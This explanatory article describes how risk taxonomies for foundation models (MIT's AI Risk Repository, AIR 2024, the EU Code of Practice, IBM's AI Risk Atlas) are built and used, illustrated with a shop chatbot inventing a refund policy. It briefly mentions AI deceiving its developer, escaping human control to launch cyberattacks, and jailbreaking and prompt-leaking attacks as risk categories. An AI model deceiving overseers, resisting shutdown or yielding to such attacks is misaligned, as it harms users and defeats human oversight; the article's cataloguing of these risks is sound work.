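# Risk taxonomies for foundation models and how they organise mitigations

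## Foundation models and the vocabulary of risk

A risk taxonomy for foundation models is a set of defined categories of what can go wrong when people build or use large, general-purpose AI models. Companies, governments and researchers publish these taxonomies so that people who approve, test or regulate AI systems don't have to identify all the risks themselves. Many taxonomies also pair each risk with measures against it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) count 74 taxonomies in *The AI Risk Repository*, an MIT catalogue they have extended several times since. The taxonomies overlap a good deal but also disagree, sometimes about what the word "risk" refers to.

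### One model, many uses

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), by a large group at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Adapting it may mean further training on narrower data (fine-tuning) or just giving it written instructions (a prompt). One of the paper's main examples was OpenAI's GPT-3, which did a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained for, given only a description of the task in ordinary language.

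That flexibility makes the risks hard to list in advance. The Stanford group attributed the difficulty to two properties, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit design, so its developer has no design from which to identify possible failures. Homogenisation means that many products are built on a few models, so any flaw in one of those models passes to everything built on it. The group added that the social impact of a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than that of a model that could be used in many unforeseen systems.

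Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a team used to build one model for one problem, such as deciding whether to approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell. Governing the model and governing its use were mostly the same job. With a foundation model they are separate jobs, because one model can have many uses with different risks. The same model might summarise a film review for a casual reader and a contract for a lawyer, and a false summary does little harm in the first case but possibly a great deal in the second. Hallucination, the production of false or unsupported content, matters when a model summarises search results but may not matter when a novelist wants ideas.

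Most organisations acquire a foundation model from a supplier that has not seen how they will use it and often provides little documentation of how it trained or tested the model. A published list of risks partly works around this by setting out everything that could matter in some use, so that each organisation can strike out what does not apply to its own.

### Six terms and a refund policy

An imaginary online clothes shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a foundation model from an outside supplier. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, but the chatbot tells a customer she has 90 days to return a coat. She sends it back on day 60, and the shop refuses to refund her.

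| Term | Meaning | In the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm, such as a flaw, a capability or a way of using the system | The model produces a fluent answer whether or not it has the shop's policy to draw on |
| Risk | The possibility that an AI system causes harm, with some likelihood and severity, whether or not anyone has estimated them | Customers may act on an invented policy and lose money |
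| Harm | Damage to people, organisations, property, society or the environment | The customer loses her refund |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | The false answer and the refused return |
| Mitigation | Any measure whose purpose is to make a harm less likely or less severe | The shop honours whatever the chatbot promised, or has it quote the policy page |
| Control | A mitigation written so that an organisation can assign it, carry it out and check it | Each month the head of support compares 200 refund chats with the policy and logs every mismatch |

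A hypothetical example shows how to estimate the size of the risk a hazard creates. Suppose the chatbot handles 40,000 refund questions a year and makes up a rule in one of every 1,000, giving 40 false answers. If one in four customers who receive a false answer acts on it, the shop should expect about ten cases a year, each costing somebody the price of a garment. A mitigation can reduce the number of false answers, the share of customers who act on them, or the loss when they do.

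Not all documents use these meanings. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) compare two official definitions of risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 31073, an international standard on risk vocabulary, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. Under the ISO definition, the shop's risks include the chance that the chatbot saves more on support staff than planned, and the customer's lost refund counts only to the extent that it affects the shop's objectives. To account for effects on people such as the customer, Golpayegani and colleagues distinguish a "consequence", the direct outcome for objectives, from an "impact", the effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment.

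*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields these terms come from distinguish them. In those fields, a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to produce harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance, or a series of them, that could plausibly lead to an incident. If a shop's chatbot tends to invent answers, a safety engineer would call that tendency the hazard. Under the OECD's definition, the hazard could equally be a single false answer that nobody had yet acted on.

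Whether that Tuesday also counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported events, includes both harm and near harm. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, such as damage to health, rights or property, and it is arguable whether one unrefunded coat qualifies. The AI Act defines only a "serious incident", with a threshold that the coat clearly does not meet. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, can cover an event with no realised harm, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports no consensus definition as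 of July 2025 and adopts one that includes near misses. The inclusive definition seems better for preventing harm, since a near miss exposes the same hazard with less damage, but a narrower one is easier to defend in a law that imposes deadlines and liability.

ISO 31073 also uses "control" in a wider sense, for any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. The narrow sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes mitigations an auditor can verify, such as "the head of support checks 200 chats a month", from those an auditor can't, such as "we tell the chatbot to be accurate". A detector is a program that flags a particular risk in a model's inputs or outputs while the system runs. The shop might install one that compares each reply with the policy text and holds back any reply the text does not support.

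### When a behaviour, a consequence and a condition are all "risks"

Published lists do not keep these terms apart. The IBM AI Risk Atlas, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), has an entry for hallucination, which is something a model does. *Reputational Risk*, an entry from the open-source finance foundation FINOS, covers something that happens to a firm after its system has failed or someone has misused it. IBM's *Lack of system transparency risk for AI* concerns insufficient documentation of a system and of the model's purpose within it, and its *Lack of data transparency risk for AI* concerns missing details about training data. These gaps in documentation are conditions that harm nobody directly, though they can leave people unable to see a harm coming.

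All of these could appear in the coat case. Nobody at the shop had written down which policy text the model could see, the model made up a rule, and a newspaper ran the story. A risk officer who ticks entries on a list counts three risks where there is a single chain of events. The officer will also struggle to score them on one scale. Testers can measure a hallucination rate, but documentation is either adequate or not, and asking how likely it is to be missing makes little sense once someone has checked. The damage to the shop's reputation depends on journalists and customers at least as much as on the model. Different people are also responsible for the remedies, and nobody can do much about "reputational damage" except prevent the events that lead to it.

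Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that most taxonomies mix harms with the mechanisms through which they surface and with their root causes, so that "dataset bias" sits beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". An auditor needs to distinguish these because she uses the harm to decide what to measure, the mechanism to decide where to probe and the cause to decide what to recommend. They draw a comparison with medicine, which distinguishes diseases from symptoms and treatments. Eticas is an auditing company presenting its own product, and the paper supports its claim about "most" taxonomies with examples rather than a count. Its taxonomy also has some of the same problem, since one of its ten top-level categories, Organisational Readiness, covers an organisation's skills and leadership and looks more like a condition than a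 harm.

When Slattery and colleagues coded 1,725 entries from existing lists of risks, they discarded 87 that did not fit their definition of a risk. One read simply "Governance - Regulation", without explaining how regulation was a danger. They also found the same word used for unrelated problems. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and a measure that prevents the leak does nothing about the surveillance. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues went further by building a taxonomy of generative AI failures alone, then linking those failures to harms through 499 publicly reported incidents.

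A mixed list can still be useful, because it includes entries that a compliance officer can check before any harm occurs, such as whether documentation exists. Problems arise when someone ranks the entries against each other, adds them up, or expects a single measure to resolve each one.

### Lists, taxonomies, atlases and ontologies

A flat list, such as a "top ten" list of security problems, does not group its entries. A risk taxonomy arranges defined categories by one or more principles, such as where a risk originates or whom it affects. A risk atlas is a taxonomy laid out for browsing, with an entry for each risk that defines it and explains why it is a concern. Some entries also include an example, which is a reported event or finding that illustrates the risk but does not indicate how common it is.

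An ontology formally defines the kinds of things in a field and how they may be related, in a form that software can use. Golpayegani and colleagues built one with a relation called "hasRisk", which ties a risk to an AI system or one of its components, and with concepts for the risk's sources, consequences and controls. The shop could record the coat case in those terms and have a program list every control relevant to invented policies. Resources called ontologies do not always relate their concepts to one another. Golpayegani and colleagues mention the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, which contains 444 concepts but no properties for relating them. A mapping is a recorded relation between a category in one taxonomy and a category in another, such as a note that IBM's "hallucination" corresponds to "confabulation" in the vocabulary of NIST, the US standards agency.

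### How the lists multiplied

The Stanford report of 2021 surveyed misuse, unfairness, environmental impact and many other topics, but did not catalogue the risks. In December of that year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a catalogue of 21 risks in six areas, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They illustrated each risk with an invented dialogue and used its origin as a clue to its mitigation. If a model leaks private data because the data were in its training set, for instance, the developer can redact the training set. They warned that origin is an imperfect guide and that reducing one risk can aggravate another. For example, filtering toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups.

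Six months later, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published the conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*. They wrote that nobody had yet proposed a comprehensive taxonomy of these risks, and they marked which of the risks in theirs had already been observed and which were only anticipated. Both versions are now dated. They cover models that produce text and exclude models that combine language with images or robotics, as well as any risk that depended on capabilities several years away. The 2021 report was presented as a starting point that would need updating.

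Other people did the updating, in parallel and mostly with new categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) drew 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. The first search by Slattery's MIT team found 43 eligible documents, and expert recommendations added 22 by March 2025 and another nine by December. All but five of these documents appeared after 2020. The total of 74, which papers from 2026 still repeat, is best read as a minimum, because the team excluded frameworks that cover only one category of risk and its count stops at the end of 2025.

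The subject also kept changing, and in November 2025 FINOS (2025) added a separate catalogue for AI agents. An agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, often through tools, with little step-by-step direction. The shop's chatbot would become an agent if the shop let it issue refunds itself. If it then invented a policy, it would pay out money under that policy before any employee had read it.

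Several groups use these lists. Bagehorn and colleagues describe companies where business owners, risk and compliance officers and ethics officers must each approve a system for a specific use before it goes into service. The atlas gives them a common set of terms and a record of the risks they considered, including those they ruled out. Developers use the lists to decide what to test. Auditors use them to set the scope of a job, which at Eticas typically covers ten to thirty subcategories. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also names policymakers and regulators among its intended readers. Regulators create some of the demand, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, once those duties apply, to identify and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment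 and Management for Intelligent Systems*, divide risk assessment into identification, which finds the possible sources of harm, and analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A taxonomy helps with identification, but the shop would still have to work out how often its chatbot makes things up.

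## How a risk taxonomy is built

Builders of a risk taxonomy usually start by choosing sources and extracting candidate risks from them. They merge duplicates, choose a principle for dividing up the remaining risks, and define each category. They then test the definitions by trying to sort real entries into the categories, a step called coding, and revise whatever doesn't work. Slattery and colleagues compared existing taxonomies and found that few described any process of revision. Their own catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, includes notes on which categories the team changed and why, so readers can follow its construction from start to finish.

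### Searching and extracting

In April 2024 the MIT team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for documents that mentioned AI along with a word such as "risk" or "harm" and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". These searches, together with citation searches and early suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them likely matches first, so they could stop after 7,945.

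That shortcut nearly made the team miss an important paper. They knew of four papers that the search had to find, and the software had ranked one of them several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different ranking model, the paper appeared within the first two records. Only 21 of the original 43 documents came from the database search. The team found 13 more by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine, so a keyword search alone would have missed about half the collection. The team also excluded documents in languages other than English and those about a single sector, such as medicine.

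Five people then copied every category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, keeping the source's wording and leaving duplicates unmerged. Weidinger's group contributed three overlapping documents, and a broad heading such as "Privacy risks" is counted separately from a specific leak. The repository's total of 1,725 is therefore a count of entries in other people's lists, although the paper at one point calls them "distinct risks". Keeping the duplicates lets readers trace each entry to its source and regroup the entries.

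The total has more than doubled since the launch in August 2024, when OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* (2024) reported over 700 risks from 43 taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version on 4 December 2025, with about 200 more risk categories. The journal *Patterns* published the accompanying paper in March 2026. The fourth version was still the latest listed in the initiative's index of resources in August 2026.

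### Two starting frameworks and what did not fit

The team noticed that some existing frameworks described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described the hazard or harm itself. No single scheme could hold both, so the team built a causal taxonomy and a domain taxonomy. They developed each through best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code entries against a published framework, examine what doesn't fit, change the framework and repeat. This is quicker than grouping hundreds of entries from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the starting framework influences how the coders interpret the entries.

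For the domain taxonomy they started from the 2022 version of Weidinger's taxonomy, because it was among the most cited in the collection, was unusually comprehensive and had already gone through several versions. Its six areas were:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a system because it seems human
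- environmental and socioeconomic harms

One author coded 100 entries against these areas. The most common misfits concerned failures and limitations of the AI system itself, attacks on the system, and competition between developers or failures of governance. Weidinger's taxonomy covers language models, and most of its areas concern the effects of a model's text on people or how people use that text, so system failures and attacks had no obvious place. The team added a seventh category for capability and safety, grouped attacks with privacy, and put competition and governance with the socioeconomic harms.

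A second batch of 100 entries showed that several labels were too closely tied to text, and led the team to add a subcategory for the welfare and rights of AI systems. The team then coded the remaining 577 entries, discussed the result among all the authors, and made only one more change to the categories. They separated AI systems that pursue their own goals, which is about what a system does, from AI systems that have dangerous capabilities, which is about what it could do. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in none of these drafts, but they are now the 24th subdomain.

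| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information; vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
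| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
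| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

That 577 entries required so little change is decent evidence that the domains fit the literature, but weaker evidence that they match the actual risks. Weidinger's 2021 paper is the most cited document in the collection, so many of the later lists probably borrowed from it.

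The causal taxonomy started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who listed eight pathways to dangerous AI. Each pathway combined a time (before or after deployment) with a cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment or independently). The coders struggled with "cause" because intent and timing seemed to be causes too. They replaced it with "actor", and then with "entity" after an expert objected that an AI system used as a tool is no more an actor than a gun is. They found that two values for each variable were enough for most clearly described risks, and they used "other" for anything mixed or unclear.

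| Variable | Values, with their share of coded entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when it occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Intentional" is broader here than in ordinary use. It covers deception by an AI system pursuing its own goal as well as fraud committed by a person using AI.

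### Coding the invented refund policy

The clothes shop's chatbot can be coded on both taxonomies. Suppose a source describes the risk as "a customer-service chatbot invents a returns policy, and customers lose money". The entity is AI because the chatbot made up the answer, the intent is coded as unintentional, and the timing is after deployment. On the domain taxonomy, the risk belongs under false or misleading information. These codes are typical of that subdomain, where Slattery and colleagues attribute 87% of entries to AI and place 75% after deployment.

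Another source might describe the same lost refund as "a shop launches a chatbot without giving it the returns policy". In that description, the entity is human, the timing is before deployment, and the best domain is probably lack of capability or robustness. A third source might describe it as "customers trust chatbots more than they should", which suggests overreliance.

The MIT coders deliberately followed each source's wording to avoid adding their own interpretations. In their notes on an early draft, an AI system "deliberately designed to be biased" is intentional, one trained with incomplete data is unintentional, and one that "may have unfair bias" could be both. The split between 42% AI and 38% human therefore shows how authors describe risks and doesn't measure how much harm AI systems and people each cause.

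A single reviewer coded each entry, taking some cases to the team. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders using the same definitions would choose the same codes. The team names this as a limitation. An organisation that wants to assign work based on the codes should have two of its staff code the same 50 risks separately and see how often they agree.

### Categories from rules: AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* based its taxonomy on 24 government and company policies instead of research papers. The researchers read every policy line by line, picked out each risk it named explicitly, and reworded overlapping risks into shared categories, a merging step that MIT skipped. For example, OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited unlicensed practice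 of professions including law, medicine, accounting and finance. The researchers recorded shared categories for legal, medical and financial advice, and separate ones for accounting and government services, which only Google had mentioned. They did all of this by hand because they worried that a language model would invent content.

The taxonomy was built from the bottom up, by grouping 314 detailed categories into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. The legal and medical categories, for example, belong to "advice in heavily regulated industries". That group, automated decision-making and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems all fall under operational misuse, which is part of "System & Operational Risks", one of the four top categories. The other three are content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

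The choice of documents determined much of the result. The team left out policies from Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba as too general to add anything. It also left out policies that tie a model's release to tests for dangerous capabilities, because it wanted risks that companies legally prohibit. A taxonomy based largely on usage policies should be strong on misuse and weaker on accidents, because these policies tell customers what they may not do with a model and cannot forbid the model's own errors, such as inventing a refund policy. The company documents show some of this imbalance. More than ten of the 13 sets of policies covered each of the three main security categories, but only six covered unsafe autonomous operation.

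Categories taken from regulations can also be political. Chinese regulation contributes categories such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", and the paper says that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. It warns that covering more categories is not necessarily better. A company that set out to prevent all 314 risks would be agreeing to censor political speech.

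The method bases every category on at least one documented policy, which makes testing for that category easier to justify. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same four levels to structure a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models.

### A short list with duties attached: the EU Code of Practice

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties under the EU's AI Act, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that deals with "systemic" risks. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. It specifies four risks:

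- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulating large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

All four risks could be very severe, but severity alone does not qualify a risk for the list. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which excludes a grave harm that older models could cause just as easily. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. Speed and irreversibility are only contributing characteristics.

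A company that signs the Code must assess the four listed risks for every model the Code covers, and look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For each listed risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If it can't show that the risks are acceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained power to enforce the general-purpose duties in the underlying law, the AI Act, on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

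*EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes six risks in the first version, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The final text lists neither as a separate risk. It places AI systems that create or improve other AI systems under loss of control, and it mentions discrimination only among the examples that a company draws on when it looks for further risks.

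The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, asked the drafters of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice to broaden the entry on discrimination and to weigh probability against severity explicitly, because evidence of bias already existed while some of the other risks were theoretical. The third draft instead moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed the change to a narrow reading of the EU AI Act, under which a risk counts only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

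CDT has a good case if the list is meant to name the harms most likely to happen. But the Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. Better evidence about bias would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how to choose which risks to list.

### Which decisions each principle helps

A principle of division is the question a builder asks about every risk to decide where it belongs in the taxonomy. Five such principles are common in taxonomies of AI risk.

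| Principle | Where it appears | Decisions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Origin in the lifecycle | The IBM AI Risk Atlas, which separates risks in training data from those in a model's output, for example | At what stage to act, and which team should do it |
| Cause | The entity variable in MIT's causal taxonomy | Whether to change the system or what people do with it |
| Kind of harm | Most of Weidinger's areas and MIT's domains | Whom to protect, what damage to measure, which specialists to consult |
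| Actor's intent | MIT's intent variable; Weidinger's malicious uses | Whether to plan for an opponent who will adapt |
| Legal duty | The EU Code's specified risks | What a company must assess and document |

The kind of harm rarely determines which mitigation to use, as leaks of personal data show. Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish a model that repeats personal details from its training data from one that reveals details somebody typed in during use. The victim's loss may be identical, but redacting the training data prevents only the first kind of leak. Preventing the second means limiting what the system retains and shows to other users. A developer therefore needs to know where the data entered to decide where to intervene, though a lawyer deciding whom to notify needs to know whose data leaked.

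Whether a harm is deliberate affects both the estimate of how often it will happen and the choice of mitigation. The estimate of ten bad refunds a year at the clothes shop assumed that the chatbot would invent rules at a steady rate. If a customer finds a phrase that reliably makes the chatbot promise a refund, and posts it online, the shop can no longer rely on that rate. Checking a random sample of chats is a reasonable control against accidents, but the shop would do better to take away the chatbot's authority to promise refunds if people are trying to cheat.

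Cause is a doubtful guide to choosing mitigations, although it looks like the most useful principle for sorting risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. But in the refund example, rewording the risk changed the entity from AI to human, while the best remedy was still to give the chatbot the actual policy. Slattery and colleagues also note that many risks come from people and systems interacting.

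Classifying risks by legal duty shows a company what a regulator can ask for, but it is also the least stable principle for organising a taxonomy. Golpayegani and colleagues built their vocabulary of AI risks from the AI Act and related standards while the Act went through seven published versions between April 2021 and July 2024. A duty to assess a risk also does not specify which measure would reduce it.

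Builders can use more than one principle. MIT keeps its two taxonomies separate so that users can combine them. Of the entries about attacks on AI systems, 69% describe humans acting intentionally, and of those about false information, 55% describe AI systems acting unintentionally. These patterns are a reason to consider access controls and attack testing for the first group and accuracy testing for the second.

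### The classical tests

Logic textbooks traditionally give three rules for a good classification. Each level should use one principle of division, the categories should not overlap, and together they should cover everything. Slattery and colleagues observed that many AI risk taxonomies let categories overlap to be comprehensive, while others stay short by leaving risks out.

Any builder can meet the rule about a single principle, since it depends only on how the builder writes the categories. MIT's causal taxonomy meets it because each variable covers one attribute, but the domain taxonomy doesn't. It puts misinformation and malicious use at the same level, although they differ mainly in intent. Coders marked 9% of the entries on false or misleading information as intentional, against 89% of those on disinformation, surveillance and influence. A wrong polling date misleads a voter whether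 or not someone intended it to, yet a reader looking for everything that could mislead voters has to search both domains. The team could have left intent to the causal taxonomy, which already has a variable for it. They probably kept a misuse domain because people expect to find one, which is a fair reason in a reference work.

No list of named risks can be complete, because nobody can list a risk that nobody has thought of. A team can still cover every relevant risk in its sources, and MIT pursued this by revising its taxonomy until every relevant entry had a place. Most lists fall well short even by that standard. The average framework in the collection covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of frameworks include risks from interacting AI systems. Adding a category called "other" makes a list formally complete, but it gives a risk officer nothing to act on.

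A taxonomy can't practically cover every risk, so it needs regular revision, but careless revision makes older records hard to interpret. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues broadened and renamed their category for leaks of personal data, they kept the old identifier as a redirect and recorded which version each audit had used. Otherwise, an auditor comparing this year's results with last year's could mistake a change of definition for a change in the system.

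Categories can be made mutually exclusive only for simple questions, and even then some entries don't fit a specific category. MIT's causal codes are exclusive because anything mixed or unclear goes into "other", which holds 20% of entries on entity and 30% on intent. Kinds of harm overlap in reality, so rewording the categories cannot remove the overlap. For example, a leaked medical record is a loss of privacy, and it may also lead to discrimination if an employer sees it.

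Defenders of overlapping categories reply that a taxonomy is mostly a tool for search. A library book listed under two subjects is easier to find. A risk officer who sees the same risk twice loses a minute, but one who never sees it may leave it untreated. This argument holds for search and also for lists that carry legal duties. The EU Code describes its five broad types of risk as overlapping in some cases. If an AI system escaped human control and launched cyberattacks, it would fall under two of the four specified risks, and the company would have to assess it under both. This would duplicate some work, but a gap in the list could mean that nobody has to assess the risk at all, which is why CDT fought over an omission.

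Overlapping categories cause trouble when people count risks. If one risk can sit in three categories, the share of risks in each category depends on how many labels the coders chose to give, and a budget divided by those shares would be arbitrary. MIT dealt with this by filing each entry under its single most relevant subdomain, even though the domains overlap. The percentages then add up, but much of the benefit of overlap for search is lost, since a user who filters the database for misinformation will miss entries on AI-generated disinformation that the coders filed under malicious use. For a database used for both counting and searching, it would be better to give each entry one primary category for counting and as many secondary ones as apply for searching.

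## The IBM AI Risk Atlas, its categories and its entries

The IBM AI Risk Atlas classifies each risk once, mostly by the stage of a model's life at which it arises. IBM publishes the atlas for free in the online documentation for watsonx, its range of AI products. In July 2025 it had 95 entries, almost twice as many as the paper it grew out of. Several oddities in its structure come from the way IBM expanded it.

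### From a white paper to an atlas

The atlas began as *Foundation models*, a white paper that IBM's AI Ethics Board published in February 2024. The board, an internal committee that oversees the company's AI ethics policies, listed 49 risks and gave each a short definition and a reason for concern. It divided them into 19 risks concerning a model's input, 17 concerning its output, and 13 "challenges", such as job losses and unsettled ownership of generated content.

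IBM's researchers already had open-source toolkits for measuring problems such as unfairness and privacy leaks in older models. Bagehorn and colleagues recall that these toolkits did not at first cover the risks specific to generative models, and that people were identifying new risks faster than anyone could measure them. They give three aims for the atlas:

- to provide a single source on known AI risks, and so a shared vocabulary
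- to find opportunities for measuring and mitigating newly identified risks, including those that researchers have neglected
- to support governance by use, in which a company works out which risks matter for each planned use of a model

The aims conflict slightly. A shared vocabulary works best if names and definitions stay the same, but keeping up with new risks means adding and rewriting entries. Governance by use needs a list that a team can get through for every project, and each addition makes that harder.

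The online atlas followed soon after the paper. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a tutorial for software built on the atlas, includes entries created on 6 March 2024. IBM renamed the "challenges" "non-technical risks" in the online atlas that Bagehorn and colleagues describe. By February 2025, IBM had also split the input risks into two categories, training data and inference, the stage at which a finished model responds to a request.

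The board's second paper, IBM's *AI agents* (March 2025), lists 13 risks, five challenges and four societal impacts. These 22 items match the 22 entries in the atlas's newest category, "agentic". The board attributed the added danger to four characteristics of agents: people can't easily see how they work, they choose their own tools, they become complex as a result, and some of their actions are irreversible. It listed only risks that agents create or make worse, so a company that uses an agent still has to consider the atlas's other 73 entries.

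Some of the growth from 49 to 95 entries comes from splitting known risks into separate entries. In 2024 a single entry, "prompt-based attacks", covered four ways of abusing a model through its instructions, including jailbreaking (getting past its safeguards) and prompt leaking (extracting its hidden instructions). By July 2025 the atlas had nine entries for prompt attacks. Separate entries are useful if the attacks need different defences, but they make the total a poor measure of how dangerous the technology has become.

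### Five categories and 31 groups

Each category contains groups that IBM calls dimensions, such as privacy or fairness. Bagehorn and colleagues give these counts for July 2025:

| Category | Entries | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | Data laws 3; privacy 3; transparency 2; intellectual property 2; accuracy 2; value alignment 2; fairness 1; robustness 1 |
| Inference | 18 | Prompt attacks 9; model-behaviour manipulation 3; privacy 3; intellectual property 2; accuracy 1 |
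| Output | 21 | Misuse 6; value alignment 5; explainability 4; intellectual property 2; fairness 2; robustness 1; privacy 1 |
| Non-technical | 18 | Societal impact 8; governance 7; legal compliance 3 |
| Agentic | 22 | Governance 6; robustness 4; societal impact 4; fairness 2; privacy 2; value alignment 2; explainability 1; computational inefficiency 1 |

The number may have changed since. IBM modified several entries on 22 October 2025, and Chen, whose team contributes to the atlas, says in IBM's *Can we trust the machines?* that "every time the technology changes, we expand the catalog."

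IBM's descriptions of the atlas do not always match its structure. The July 2025 paper introduces "five categories based on where the risk originates" but names only four, leaving out agentic. IBM's project page for the atlas still described four categories in March 2026. The paper's omission is understandable, since "agentic" refers to a type of system rather than an origin of risk.

### Traditional, amplified, specific

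IBM also labels each entry by how the risk relates to older AI. A "traditional" risk applies to older models as well as generative ones. An "amplified" risk was known before, but generative AI makes it worse. A "specific" risk comes with generative AI. "Specific" is a better label than IBM's original one, "new", because it will not go out of date, though IBM still labelled hallucination "New to generative AI" in December 2024.

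The label is most useful to a company that already manages older AI. Suppose the clothes shop from the earlier examples has long used a conventional model to flag suspicious returns and now adds its chatbot. The atlas labels reidentification (working out who someone is from supposedly anonymous data) as traditional, so the shop can start from its existing privacy checks. Data bias is labelled as amplified. The shop may already compare how often the older model flags customers from different groups, but that comparison won't detect a chatbot that is less helpful to some of them. Hallucination is labelled as specific to generative AI, and the shop probably has no control for it.

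Only some of a company's experience with earlier AI carries over to foundation models. Of the 49 risks in IBM's 2024 paper, eight were traditional, 18 amplified and 23 new. Six of the eight traditional risks concerned training data, which a company has little control over if it buys its model from a supplier. Twelve of the 23 new risks concerned output, which the company's customers see directly.

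IBM doesn't explain how much worse a risk has to become before it counts as amplified, and it has reclassified some entries. It labelled exposing personal information and legal accountability as new in the 2024 paper, but as amplified in the February 2025 index of the atlas that Bagehorn and colleagues describe. The labels also don't indicate severity. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, is labelled traditional but could still do a company more harm than any other risk.

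The agentic entries use a different baseline: foundation models that are not agents. IBM's *Unauthorized use risk for AI*, for example, has the label "Amplified by agentic AI". If the shop went straight from its returns model to an agent that issues refunds, some of these "amplified" risks would be new to it. The shop should therefore compare each entry with the systems it has managed before deciding that an existing control is enough.

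### The hallucination entry, field by field

The atlas's entries share a format. The table summarises one entry, IBM's *Hallucination risk for AI*, as of June 2025. Its related risks come from a screenshot that Bagehorn and colleagues published in March 2025.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Output |
| Dimension | Robustness |
| Label | Specific to generative AI |
| Description | Content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or input |
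| Reason for concern | False output can mislead users, spread into other work, and harm both the users and the owners of a model |
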